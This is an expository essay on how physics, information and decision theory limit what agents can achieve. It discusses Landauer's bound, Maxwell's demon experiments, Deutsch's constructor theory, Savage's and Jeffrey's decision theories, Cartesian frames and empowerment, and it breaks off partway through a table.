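*Q* is the heat released for each bit erased, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In a warm room (300 K), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The bound does not apply to steps that can be run backwards, such as turning a coin over, because they do not reduce the number of possible states. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett later showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps.

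Landauer's bound helps solve a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell published in *Theory of Heat* (1871). Maxwell imagined a tiny being who watches the molecules in a gas and opens a door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. The being would make one side hotter without doing any work, which the second law forbids. In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing one molecule. The being inserts a partition in the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. The molecule then pushes the partition towards the empty half, doing at most *kT* ln 2 of work. In the usual solution, the being gains nothing overall, because clearing its memory takes at least as much work.

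Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, generalised Szilard's result. In ordinary thermodynamics, the most work one can extract from a system at constant temperature is the fall in its free energy, −Δ*F*. With feedback, the limit becomes

> W ≤ −ΔF + kT ln 2 × I

where *I* is the information gained, in bits. With the coin agent's 10% sensor, someone operating Szilard's box could extract at most 0.53 *kT* ln 2 per cycle on average. The review *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (2012) explains that the ordinary second law returns once one includes the cost of erasing the information.

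### Testing the bounds

Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues (2010) built a version of Maxwell's demon. They tethered a pair of joined plastic beads, each about 0.3 micrometres wide, to a glass surface in liquid so that the pair could rotate. An electric field made rotation in one direction like climbing a spiral staircase. Molecules in the liquid kept knocking the beads, usually down the stairs but sometimes up. A camera tracked the beads, and when they had moved up far enough, a computer shifted the field to stop them from falling back.

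The beads climbed, gaining more free energy than the field had supplied as work. The extra energy came from the heat of the liquid and equaled 28% of the maximum that the information could have provided. The gain shrank when the researchers lengthened the delay between observing the beads and shifting the field, because the beads had often moved again by then. The camera and computer used far more energy than the beads gained, so the experiment tested how much energy information can yield but did not produce a useful engine.

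Antoine Bérut and colleagues (2012) tested Landauer's bound with a glass bead 2 micrometres wide. A laser held the bead in water in one of two neighbouring traps, which represented 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side, and raised the barrier again. The bead usually ended on that side wherever it had started. They repeated the erasure at different speeds and calculated the heat released from the bead's movements. Slower erasures released less heat on average, and the average levelled off close to Landauer's bound of *kT* ln 2. Individual erasures sometimes released less than the bound because the water happened to push the bead the right way, but the average did not fall below it.

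The coin calculation applies here too. An erasure that works only 90% of the time removes 0.53 bits, not 1, so it can take as little as 0.53 *kT* ln 2 of energy. Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer (2014) did a more precise test, using rapid electrical corrections to hold a particle as if it were in two traps. They found that very slow erasure took an average of 0.71 *kT*, with an uncertainty of 0.03, compared with Landauer's figure of 0.69 *kT*.

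Physicists still dispute how far the theory extends. In 2009 Sagawa and Ueda argued that erasure alone can take less energy than Landauer's minimum in a suitably asymmetric memory, as long as measurement takes correspondingly more. Raoul Dillenschneider and Eric Lutz published a critical comment, and Sagawa and Ueda replied. *Counterexamples to the Theory of Thermodynamics With Feedback* (2013) rejects their theory more broadly. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) points out that Sagawa and Ueda's analysis needs several assumptions that feedback does not have to satisfy in general, including a perfectly reversible feedback step and another assumption that the paper calls physically unrealistic. It derives work limits that do not need these assumptions.

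The philosopher John Norton has a more basic objection. He argues that the standard proofs treat molecular machines as if they could move smoothly through each step while creating almost no entropy, although random knocks would drive them backwards nearly as often as forwards. He calculates that making a step 20 times as likely to be complete as not creates entropy of at least *k* ln 20, more than four times Landauer's minimum, before the machine has erased anything. The experiments do not refute him, because they counted the heat from the particle but not the energy that the lasers and electronics used to guide it. If he is right, any complete device would have to dissipate more than Landauer's figure.

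### Do the bounds matter in practice?

Anything an agent does at an everyday scale takes far more energy than these minimums. Lifting a 5-gram coin by a centimetre to turn it over takes about 5 × 10⁻⁴ joules. Erasing the record of which side was up could in principle take less than 10⁻¹⁷ of that energy.

Chips waste less energy but are still far from the limit. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can do a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. It is a little unfair to compare this with the minimum for erasing one bit, because each operation involves switching many transistors and moving data around. But even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the chip would be using about 15,000 times the minimum energy for erasing them.

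Nerve cells also use a lot of energy to send information. Simon Laughlin and colleagues (1998) measured the energy used for signals in a blowfly's eye in molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel. Sending one bit across a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, took about 10,000 molecules, and sending it along a cell took a hundred to a thousand times as many. The machinery that assembles proteins inside cells is much more efficient. Christopher Kempes and colleagues (2017) estimated that it uses only about ten times Landauer's minimum for each amino acid it adds.

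| Process | Approximate energy used, as a multiple of *kT* ln 2 |
|---|---|
| Adding one amino acid to a protein | 10 (compared with the minimum for that step) |
| Sending one bit across a blowfly's synapse | 300,000 |
| One 16-bit operation on a B200 chip | 150 million |
| Lifting a coin to turn it over | 170 million billion |

These figures support a common objection to using fundamental physics to understand agents. Physical laws give limits for single particles and for extreme cases, but people, animals and machines operate in between. What they can do depends on muscles, tools, prices and other people, and we can learn almost nothing about those from the value of *kT* ln 2.

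The objection seems right about Landauer's bound, and Li's paper is a good example of the problem. Li argues that an agent's power supply and Landauer's bound together limit how complex its changes of mental state can be, and compares the role of this limit to that of the speed of light. Li also argues that the limit forces any intelligent agent to develop symbols, logic and language. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at Landauer's bound. Even if each of the brain's several hundred trillion synapses passed on ten signals a second, the total would be about a million times smaller. Because the brain is so far from reaching the limit, the limit is unlikely to explain why people have language.

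Energy still restricts what brains do. A person's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and most of its cells are quiet at any moment, probably because keeping them all active would take too much energy. But this restriction comes from how much energy actual nerve cells use, and it would be nearly the same if Landauer's minimum were zero.

The objection is much weaker against the limits on information, because neither Ashby's inequality nor Touchette and Lloyd's contains Boltzmann's constant, the temperature, or anything else that becomes negligible for large objects. An agent with the 10% sensor fails one time in ten whether the coin is the size of a molecule or a dinner plate. A driver in fog has to slow down, even with a powerful engine and good brakes, because she is getting less information about the road. Engineers also use these ideas. *Information-theoretic formulation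 of dynamical systems* (2021) treats control as using sensor information to reduce uncertainty, and applies this to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

Living cells may run into limits of this kind all the time. A cell that needs a steady number of some molecule has to detect when there are too many or too few and adjust production. It does this using other molecules, which it makes in limited numbers and at random moments. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions work by Ioannis Lestas, Glenn Vinnicombe and Johan Paulsson (2010) showing that the number of these signalling events limits how well the cell can suppress fluctuations. They found that the size of the fluctuations falls at best with the fourth root of the number of events. To halve the fluctuations, a cell would need at least 16 times as many signals, and to reduce them to a tenth, at least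 10,000 times as many. Each signal takes energy and materials to make, so the cell may be left with fluctuations that more signals would reduce.

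## Is everything that physical law permits achievable?

People rarely fail at a task because they can't meet its minimum requirements for energy and information. More often, nobody knows how to do it. In 1800 the materials for a radio transmitter were all available, but nobody knew that radio waves existed. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that only the laws of nature and a lack of knowledge can prevent something from being achieved.

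### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that every physical change the laws of nature don't forbid is "achievable given the right knowledge". The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* reprints the passage. He reasons that some changes, such as faster-than-light communication, never happen because the laws forbid them, while others, such as the formation of stars from hydrogen, happen spontaneously. The rest happen only where the right knowledge exists. Air and water become a tree because of knowledge in the tree's genes, and raw materials become a radio telescope because people know how to build one.

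His argument is indirect:

1. Suppose that no technology could ever bring about a certain change, whatever anyone knew.
2. That fact would be a regularity in nature, which people could test.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
5. So the laws of nature forbid the change.

Step 1 supposes that nobody could bring the change about, not just that nobody ever does. Perhaps nobody will ever make a solid gold ball a kilometre wide, but that would be an accident, since people with enough gold and the right knowledge could make one. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch calls an obstacle "parochial" if it comes only from a lack of knowledge or wealth. He argues that an obstacle amounts to a law only if it would remain whatever anyone knew. This requires a firm distinction between laws and accidents, and Deutsch rejects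 Ramsey and Lewis's view that laws only summarise what happens.

Barnum (2012) reviewed the book and found many of its arguments persuasive but its conclusions often sweeping. Step 3 is certainly sweeping, because scientists can look for an explanation of every regularity without any guarantee that one exists. But Deutsch could drop it, because if attempts at a change would fail no matter what anyone knew, and nothing deeper explained this, the regularity could itself count as a basic law. Step 4 is more doubtful, because explanations often combine a law with facts about how things happen to be arranged.

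### Tasks and constructors

Physicists usually start from the state of the world at one time and use laws of motion to work out what happens next. Constructor theory, which Deutsch proposed in the 2012 paper, starts from which changes are possible to cause and which are impossible. (The theory's website lists the published version as *The Philosophy of Constructor Theory* (2013).) Deutsch compares two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine fails: its axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, and the machine would violate a conservation law. Both may be true, but an inventor who understood only the first might waste years improving the axle.

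The theory has three main terms:

- A **task** is a set of changes, each from a starting state to a final state. Turning a coin over is the task {heads → tails, tails → heads}.
- A **constructor** is anything that can cause such changes and keep its ability to cause them again. Catalysts, heat engines and factories are approximate examples.
- A task is **possible** if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably a constructor could perform it. Otherwise it is impossible.

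No real machine is perfect. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) explains that a task is possible if a series of ever better machines could come as close to perfection as one liked.

A constructor must remain able to repeat its task, because otherwise a hidden supply could make an impossible task look possible. For example, a machine that lights a room until its battery runs out is not a constructor for lighting the room, because it uses up its own ability to do so. A correct description counts the charged battery among the things that the task changes, so that nobody mistakes the machine for one that creates energy from nothing.

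A task can be possible without ever being performed. Deutsch and Marletto (2025), in *Constructor theory of time*, also insist that every task is either possible or impossible, so the theory's basic laws contain no probabilities.

This sense of "possible" is stricter than consistency with the laws of motion. The molecules in a warm stone floor are constantly jostling, and the laws of motion allow many of them to push upwards together and throw a pebble into the air. But no machine could make a floor do this repeatedly while changing nothing else, because that would turn heat entirely into work. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) treats this difference between a possible task and a permitted process as central. So some events that the laws of motion permit are not achievable, and Deutsch's claim holds only if the laws that forbid things include the second law of thermodynamics.

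Constructor theory is still largely a set of conjectures. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) reviews ways to test its principles. One proposed experiment would test whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses. A negative result might mean that one of the theory's principles is wrong, but it could also mean that gravity is not quantum. Neither result would show whether everything physical law permits is achievable given the right knowledge.

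### Does the claim say anything?

The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the objection that Deutsch's claim is a tautology, because people can obviously solve a problem if they know how to solve it. The essay answers that the important part of the claim is that there are no barriers to knowledge. *Book Review*, a summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, gives much the same answer. A chimpanzee will never understand trigonometry, but Deutsch thinks nothing is beyond human understanding in that way.

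This reply defends the claim by adding a second one, that people can acquire the necessary knowledge. Deutsch's argument is meant to show that for every change the laws of physics permit, some knowledge would be enough to bring it about, but it does not show that people can acquire that knowledge.

Even without the addition, the claim is not quite empty. If nothing else dependably caused anything in Steward's world, where the only law is about red things turning blue and back, nobody there could learn how to move a chair, although no law would forbid moving one. They would fail because there were no laws they could use. Deutsch might say that this failure would itself be a regularity, and so a law, but it would be strange to call a lack of usable laws a law against moving chairs, and doing so would make his claim start to look true by definition. It is more interesting as a claim about our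 world, where dependable causes are so common that knowledge is nearly always useful.

### Starting conditions and resources

A change may break no physical law and still be out of reach because of where people start and what they have. For example, if the standard theory of cosmology is right, no signal sent from here will ever reach a galaxy 20 billion light-years away, whatever anyone knows. No law is specifically about that galaxy. The signal can't reach it because of the speed of light and the expansion of space, combined with the galaxy's distance from us.

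Deutsch's best reply is to include the circumstances in the description of the change. His claim covers changes made "in a given time with given resources or under any other conditions". On that reading, the laws forbid affecting a galaxy *from 20 billion light-years away*.

One of his examples shows how resources can move the boundary. Suppose someone has a mass *m* of hydrogen and wants at least a larger mass *M* of gold. By relativity, the extra mass has to come from energy, so the task is impossible if the energy supply *E* is too small:

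> E < (M − m)c²

Under the laws of physics, making 2 kilograms of gold from 1 kilogram of hydrogen takes at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about what a large power station generates in three years. Deutsch thinks one could do it with far more energy than that, by using a particle accelerator to create the missing matter, but he expects that no real machine could get close to the minimum.

Deutsch also distinguishes tasks for which everything needed is supplied from tasks that include obtaining it. He calls the second kind "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on what is available nearby.

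He hopes that the laws will eventually explain these local facts too. Under constructor theory's composition principle, if two tasks are possible, so is doing one after the other. If people can get metal from ore and make a pump from metal, they can make a pump from ore. Marletto and colleagues point out that this principle constrains how the universe began, because the early universe had to supply raw materials for constructors. If such principles fixed the whole initial state, starting conditions would follow from the laws, and step 4 of Deutsch's argument would be safe. But this is a conjecture, and it is hard to see how principles about which tasks are possible could determine how far Mars is from Earth on a particular day.

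Including the circumstances protects Deutsch's claim but makes it less encouraging, because the more facts one holds fixed, the more goals the laws forbid. If determinism were true and one held fixed everything about the world, including what people know, the laws would forbid everything that does not happen.

### Getting the knowledge in time

The right knowledge may exist in principle but be out of human reach. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees on the grounds that natural selection shaped our brains for reproducing, not for understanding black holes. It adds that science already faces physical and economic limits as well as cognitive ones.

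Deutsch answers that appealing to things nobody could ever understand is like appealing to magic. He also argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand any explanation just as a computer with enough memory and time can run any program. He claims only that people can solve their problems, not that they will. This is a serious reply to Rees, but it leaves the economic and physical limits in place, because nobody has unlimited memory or time.

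Time is a greater difficulty. Suppose a patient will die in June unless her doctors find a cure. One exists, but discovering it would take ten years by any method now known. On Deutsch's view, curing her by June is achievable given the right knowledge. So is discovering the cure by June, because the right knowledge could include the cure itself. Deutsch's view is correct that her problem is a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't account for how long that knowledge takes to acquire.

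Some knowledge may also be gone for good. Aristotle wrote dialogues that survive only in fragments. The only knowledge a printer would need to produce a complete copy of one is the text. But if every manuscript has rotted or burned, the remaining traces may be scattered through the soil, the air, and light that left Earth long ago and that nobody can overtake. Deutsch can reply that reconstructing the dialogue *from what is left within our reach* is a different task, which the laws forbid if too little information remains. He may be right, but then losing the last manuscript moved a goal from achievable to forbidden, though the laws did not change.

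### Possible for whom?

A task is possible if some constructor could perform it, even if a particular person could not. Deutsch argues that this difference matters less than it seems, because people can build machines to do what their bodies cannot. He imagines a universal constructor, a programmable machine that could perform every possible task. People could program a robot with any instructions they can follow. If other beings knew how to perform a task that this robot could not, they could build their own robot, and the two together could do everything that either could. Deutsch thinks it implausible that any physical law forbids such cooperation.

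He defines an agent's wealth as everything it could bring about without creating new knowledge. The flight controller's wealth includes sending repair instructions but not building a spacecraft. In time she could learn to build one, or pay people who already know how.

This answers the objection for someone who cares only about the result. But a runner who wants to complete a marathon on her own legs gains nothing from a machine that could carry her round the course. Tasks in constructor theory also don't specify particular objects. Deutsch says that turning the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself is not a task, but doing this to a structure with the same specification is. People's goals are often about particular things or people. The controller wants to warn a specific crew, and someone in mourning wants the person who died back.

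Physical law can also permit a machine for each case of a task while forbidding a single machine that handles every case. A qubit, the simplest quantum system that can store information, can behave like an arrow pointing in some direction. Deutsch and Marletto note that for any given line in space, a constructor could reverse arrows that point along it. But quantum theory forbids a single constructor that reverses every arrow without receiving information about its direction. An agent that wants to be able to reverse any arrow therefore needs that information, and no extra strength or skill could replace it.

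### Three goals

Deutsch's division gives different results for three goals.

| Goal | Do the laws forbid it? | What could knowledge change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message faster than light | Yes, from any starting point | Nothing |
| Warning the crew within 3 minutes | Yes, given the distance and the fact that only people on Earth know of the fault | Nothing now, but earlier knowledge might have helped |
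| Curing a disease that nobody can yet cure | No known law does | Everything, if a cure is possible |

The first answer depends on the theory of relativity. Deutsch thinks any scientific theory may prove false, so people can be wrong about which goals physical law forbids.

A task in constructor theory does not specify how long it takes, but one could express the deadline in the second goal by including a timer in the task. At the start, a three-minute timer beside the crew has just begun to run, and only people on Earth know about the pump. At the end, the crew know about the pump and the timer is still running. No constructor could bring about that change when the crew are 12 light-minutes from Earth.

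No known physical law forbids a cure for dementia, but an undiscovered one might. Deutsch observes that disputes over whether people could achieve immortality or controlled fusion have relied more on intuition than on fundamental theory. Existing physics can rule a task out, but it usually cannot show that a task is possible until someone has designed a way to do it. Healthy people show that the end state of a cure is possible, but not that a sick person can reach it. The answer may also depend on what counts as a cure. A treatment might stop dementia and even regrow brain tissue, yet leave the memories held in the old tissue permanently lost.

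### A perfect adviser

Suppose an agent had an adviser who always told her the plan most likely to succeed. Let *p* be her chance of reaching a goal without the adviser, and *q* her chance if she follows the adviser's plan. Lack of knowledge then lowers her chance of success by *q* − *p*, and the remaining chance of failure, 1 − *q*, has some other cause.

| Goal | Chance without the adviser | Chance with the adviser |
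|---|---|---|
| Making a covered coin end heads up | 50% | 100% |
| Restarting the pump with one of 100 codes in a single attempt | 1% | 100% |
| Stopping exactly 1,000 metres away in 10 seconds, with acceleration of at most 10 metres per second squared | 0% | 0% |
| Warning the crew within 3 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Lack of knowledge is the only obstacle in the cases of the coin and the pump, and it is not an obstacle in the cases of the vehicle and the warning. Given a month, the adviser could explain how to build a faster vehicle, but no amount of preparation time would let anyone send a message across 12 light-minutes in 3 minutes. So to separate limits of knowledge from limits of law, one must also specify which tools the agent has and how long she has to improve them.

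What the adviser knows also matters. An adviser on Earth could not know what is happening on Mars at this moment without breaking the light-speed limit, so a realistic adviser would have to rely on signals that had reached Earth. It also could not reliably say whether a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour, if quantum mechanics is right that nothing yet determines the outcome.

How much remains out of reach depends heavily on when the adviser arrives. If the adviser speaks to the controller now, the warning will reach the crew too late. If the adviser had noticed a faint sign of trouble in readings that reached Earth half an hour ago, the controller could have warned the crew in time. A month ago, the adviser could have told the crew to replace the pump. Physical law didn't change, but a goal that once required only knowledge became impossible as time passed. Distant galaxies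 also become unreachable over time, regardless of what anyone knows.

With unlimited time and good advice, an agent could overcome most limits that come from poor tools. It would remain limited by physical law, by the materials and information still within reach, and by other agents. For example, two chess players could not both win a game, even if each had a perfect adviser.

Even then, the agent would have to follow the advice. The controller's colleague who dreads telephones already knows that calling is the best plan, and Locke's drunkard knows that he should stay at home. The adviser might know of a treatment for the dread, or of a remark that would keep the drunkard out of the tavern, though such a remark may not exist.

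Deutsch raises a similar problem about humanity as a whole, asking whether, for every possible task, some message from space could make us do it and leave us just as ready to obey the next message. He considers threats, bargains and tricks, and doubts that any would work reliably. He therefore guesses that humans are not universal constructors, although we could probably build one. He suggests that no one can program us to perform every possible task, because we may not want to.

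## How do formal theories of agency separate goals from options?

Deutsch's guess about universal constructors depends on the distinction between what people could do and what they would be willing to do. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, makes this distinction by representing an agent's goals and options as separate mathematical objects. A law of nature can therefore restrict the options without changing the goals.

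### Utility and options

A decision problem in its standard form has a set of options, a set of states (circumstances that the agent does not choose) and a map that gives an outcome for each pairing of an option with a state. The agent's goals enter separately, as a utility function *u* that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. If she thinks state *e* has probability *p*(*e*), and *a*·*e* is the outcome of option *a* in that state, the option's expected utility is

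> EU(a) = Σ p(e) u(a·e)

The theory advises her to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing a route. The highway always gets her there on time. The seaside road has a nice view in sunshine but makes her late in rain. Then she discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather.

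| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the seaside road has an expected utility of about 4.3, so she should take the highway until she learns of the country road. The discovery gives her a new option without changing what she likes. She would have enjoyed a fast drive with a view just as much before she knew that one was available.

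Laws of nature affect the options and the map. Suppose the flight controller assigns a utility of 100 to warning the crew in time, 10 to warning them late and 0 to never warning them. None of her options leads to a timely warning in any state, so the 100 is never used in comparing them. Raising it to a million would not change her best option. Garrabrant and colleagues call the set of outcomes that appear somewhere in the table its *image*. In the speed-limit picture, physical law limits the image, but utility can still rank outcomes outside it.

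This leaves it unclear where the number 100 comes from. Economists often infer utilities from choices, but an observer could not learn how much the controller values a timely warning by watching her choose between her actual options.

### Savage's impossible acts

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known method for inferring utilities from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, those preferences determine a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. But the person must have preferences among far more acts than she could perform, because Savage counts any assignment of outcomes to states as an act. With two states (the crew's radio is on or off) and three outcomes, there are 3² = 9 acts, and the controller can perform two of them. Savage's full theorem requires infinitely many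 states, and therefore infinitely many acts.

Three of the nine acts are constant, meaning they give the same outcome in every state. The controller can perform one of them by staying silent, so that the crew never hear from her. She can't perform the other two, because one would have to warn the crew late, and the other in time, even with their radio off.

Savage needed constant acts to separate what a person values from what she believes. If the controller prefers sending a message to staying silent, she may care a great deal about a late warning, or care only a little but feel sure that the radio is on. Her beliefs about the radio don't affect a choice between two constant acts, because each gives her the same outcome whether the radio is on or off. Savage therefore defined preferring one outcome to another as preferring the constant act that yields the first to the one that yields the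 second. He could then measure her beliefs by asking whether she would rather receive a good outcome if the radio is on or if it is off.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this in a 1971 letter to Savage. He described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The theory requires the man to rank an act that results in her recovery in every state, including those in which she dies. Savage replied that he could contemplate her dying medically and still returning to her husband in good health.

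People can probably form such preferences, since they can want things they know to be impossible. But then Savage's theory infers goals partly from what people would wish for if the laws of nature allowed it, and not from choices alone. An observer could ask people about these preferences but could never offer them the choice.

Constant acts can look less strange than they are because a decision problem leaves out most of the world. In the driver's table, the highway is worth 5 in any weather, but its value would vary in a more detailed table that included crashes and closed lanes. Savage called such simplified problems small worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the best act in a small world may not be the best in a larger one.

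Richard Jeffrey avoided constant acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by attaching both probability and desirability to propositions. The desirability of a proposition *X* is the average utility of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how likely each would be if *X* were true:

> des(X) = Σ P(w | X) u(w)

This measures how welcome the news that *X* is true would be. The controller can prefer the news that "the crew were warned in time" to the news that "the crew were warned late" without imagining an act that brings about either one in every state. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", so options are a small part of what the agent has preferences about.

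His theory has two problems. The first is that an act can be bad news without doing any harm. The controller's taking her umbrella is evidence of a wet day, but leaving it at home would not keep the rain away. Causal decision theorists therefore keep states separate from acts, as Savage did.

The second concerns impossible goals directly. Calculating *P*(*w* | *X*) requires dividing by the probability of *X*, so the desirability of a proposition with probability zero is undefined. If the controller were absolutely certain that no timely warning could occur, the formula could not be used to calculate how much she wants one. She can avoid this problem by admitting a tiny chance that relativity is wrong. The size of that chance does not matter, because desirability measures how good the news would be if it came. Someone who wants pi to be rational cannot avoid the problem this way if she fully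 accepts the proof that it isn't. She can still have the desire, but Jeffrey's formula cannot represent it.

### Bodily acts, decisions and tryings

Neither Savage nor Jeffrey settled what an agent should count as an option. The obvious candidates are bodily acts, such as pressing a key, but the body may fail. Suppose the controller has injured her hand, and there is a 30% chance that it will not respond. Pressing the transmit key would send a full message, worth 10. She could instead give a voice command that sends a short automatic alarm, worth 8. She has time for only one, and sending nothing is worth 0.

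If her options are bodily acts, pressing the key seems best, because 10 is more than 8. If her options are attempts, her hand's condition is one of the states, and trying to press the key has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should use the voice command. This is better advice, because the first answer ignores a risk she knows about.

Brian Hedden argued in "Options and the Subjective Ought" (2012) that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make. He was concerned with the "ought" that guides a person who lacks some of the facts. He thought that what she ought to do in this sense should depend only on her own mind, and that she must be able to do it. Pressing a key, for example, does not meet both conditions, because an unnoticed injury could, without changing her beliefs or desires, leave her unable to press it.

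Holguín and Lederman argue that tryings are good candidates for options. Philosophers such as Pollock have proposed that an option must be something a person cannot fail to do if she tries. Trying passes this test if it is agentially perfect, meaning that anyone who tries to try does try. The guarantee is also more secure for trying than for other things that might pass the test. If people could fail to try, someone might try to try to do one of those other things, fail to try, and so not do it.

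Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how treating options as decisions can give a different result from treating them as tryings. If options are decisions, deciding tonight to drink the toxin tomorrow looks like the best one, because it brings a million dollars whatever happens afterwards. Hedden could answer that you are unable to make this decision, so it is not an option. If options are tryings, the main choice comes tomorrow, when trying to drink would bring you only a day's illness. None of tomorrow's options affects whether you get the money, so the money is no reason to drink, but this version of the problem also leaves out what made it puzzling.

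Physical law can limit an agent's options even when those options are mental acts such as decisions. Justis Koon's "Options Must Be External" (2020) argues that Hedden's two conditions together leave nobody with any options. A brain chip like the one in Holguín and Lederman's example could block any given decision without affecting a woman's beliefs or desires until she began to make it. She could not make that decision, so it would not be one of her options. If options depend only on beliefs and desires, the decision is not an option for anyone who shares hers either, even without a chip. The same argument applies to every decision. Koon avoids this result by accepting that options depend on facts outside a person's beliefs and desires, and those facts include the condition of her brain.

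Counting tryings as options also puts goals back into the list, because each trying is an attempt at something in particular. On Holguín and Lederman's view, the controller can try to warn the crew in time or merely try to warn them late, and she might press the same key for both. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows of a table as the same act, for the purposes of the decision, if they have the same outcome in every column, which lets us delete one. But the rows are duplicates only if nobody reacts to the difference between the attempts. In Holguín and Lederman's chess example, the friend would notice a half-hearted game and be devastated, so what the player tries to do changes the outcome even if she loses either way.

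### Cartesian frames

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed a theory of options that leaves goals out at first. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of ways the agent can choose to be, a set of ways the environment can be, and a map that assigns a possible world to each pair. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that one can add utilities later.

Garrabrant (2020), in a talk also called *Cartesian Frames*, defines what an agent can bring about in terms of sets of possible worlds:

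- A set is **ensurable** if at least one of the agent's choices leads to a world in the set whatever the environment does.
- A set is **preventable** if at least one choice leads to a world outside the set whatever the environment does.
- A set is **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In the controller's case, she can send a message or stay silent, and the crew's radio may be on or off.

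| | Crew's radio on | Crew's radio off |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | Warned late | Never warned |
| Stay silent | Never warned | Never warned |

By staying silent, she can prevent "warned late" and ensure "never warned". She cannot ensure "warned late" or prevent "never warned", because the radio may be off. "Warned in time" is in no cell, so she cannot ensure it. It counts as preventable by Garrabrant's definition, since neither row contains it, although it would be odd to say that she had prevented anything.

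None of the three outcomes is controllable, which shows how strict the definition is. In the ordinary sense, the controller has some control over a late warning, because she makes the difference whenever the radio is on, but Garrabrant requires a guarantee. In another of his examples, an agent who can see the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella, but in one possible environment a meteor hits the Earth before she is born. She then controls nothing, because she can't prevent a set of worlds that contains the meteor world or ensure one that lacks it. She can still ensure that *if* there is no meteor, she carries an umbrella. So the definition is not much use for everyday purposes until one chooses which environments to include, and leaving one out means assuming that it will not occur.

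If someone confirms that the crew's radio is on, the second column disappears. A late warning then becomes controllable, because the controller can both ensure and prevent it. One could also treat the controller and the crew as a single agent that sets both the radio and the transmitter. This agent has four rows and one column, and it too controls whether the crew are warned late, but "warned in time" still appears in no cell. Including the controller's friends in the agent, as Aristotle's account of choice allows, gives it more control without adding any outcome to the image.

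Information can also increase control. An agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather controls only whether she has one. If she can see the weather first, Garrabrant's frame gains two rows, one for carrying an umbrella only in rain and one for carrying it only in sunshine. She can then also control whether she is properly equipped for the weather. Learning the state of the radio before acting would add similar rows for the flight controller but no new outcomes, because "send only if it is on" would have the same outcomes as always sending, and "send only if it is off" the same outcomes as never sending.

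Garrabrant also proves that an agent cannot observe anything it controls. To observe something, in his sense, is to be able to make any choice conditional on it. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether she carries an umbrella. She could then adopt the policy of carrying one if and only if she doesn't, which is a contradiction.

A faster-than-light transmitter would produce a contradiction of the same form. The reply would let the controller observe whether she sends her message before she decides whether to send it. Garrabrant's theorem rules this out without using any physics. But it does not identify which assumption is false, because it is also consistent with the reply arriving early and the controller having no choice about sending.

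The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose among the rows. An incompatibilist could say that if determinism is true, the correct frame for the controller has only one row, because the past and the laws of nature leave her only one thing to do. She would then be like the powerless bystander in Garrabrant's introduction, who controls nothing but counts as observing everything. Cartesian frames don't answer the consequence argument, because they describe what follows from having several options without explaining what makes it true that an agent has them.

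### Measuring control without a goal

Garrabrant's definitions list what an agent can guarantee. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a single number for how much an agent can influence, whatever it wants. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more places it can reach, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello also do better on average when they have more moves available. All these cases involve having more options, so Klyubin and his colleagues looked for a measure of options that did not depend on the agent's goal.

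A simple count of actions would be misleading, because two actions may have the same effect and one action may have unpredictable effects. They defined *empowerment* instead as the most information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later sensor readings:

> Empowerment = max I(A; S)

*A* is the sequence of actions, *S* is the later reading, and *I* is the mutual information between them, in bits. The maximum is over every probability distribution the agent might use to choose its actions. These distributions serve only to measure the channel and need not describe what the agent will do.

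Suppose the Mars ship echoes every message back to Earth, and the controller's sensor is a display of these echoes. For the next 24 minutes, nothing she sends can affect the display, so her empowerment is 0 bits. After that, it depends on what she can send and how well the link works.

| What the controller can do | What the display shows after 24 minutes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Send any of four codes | The code she sent | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
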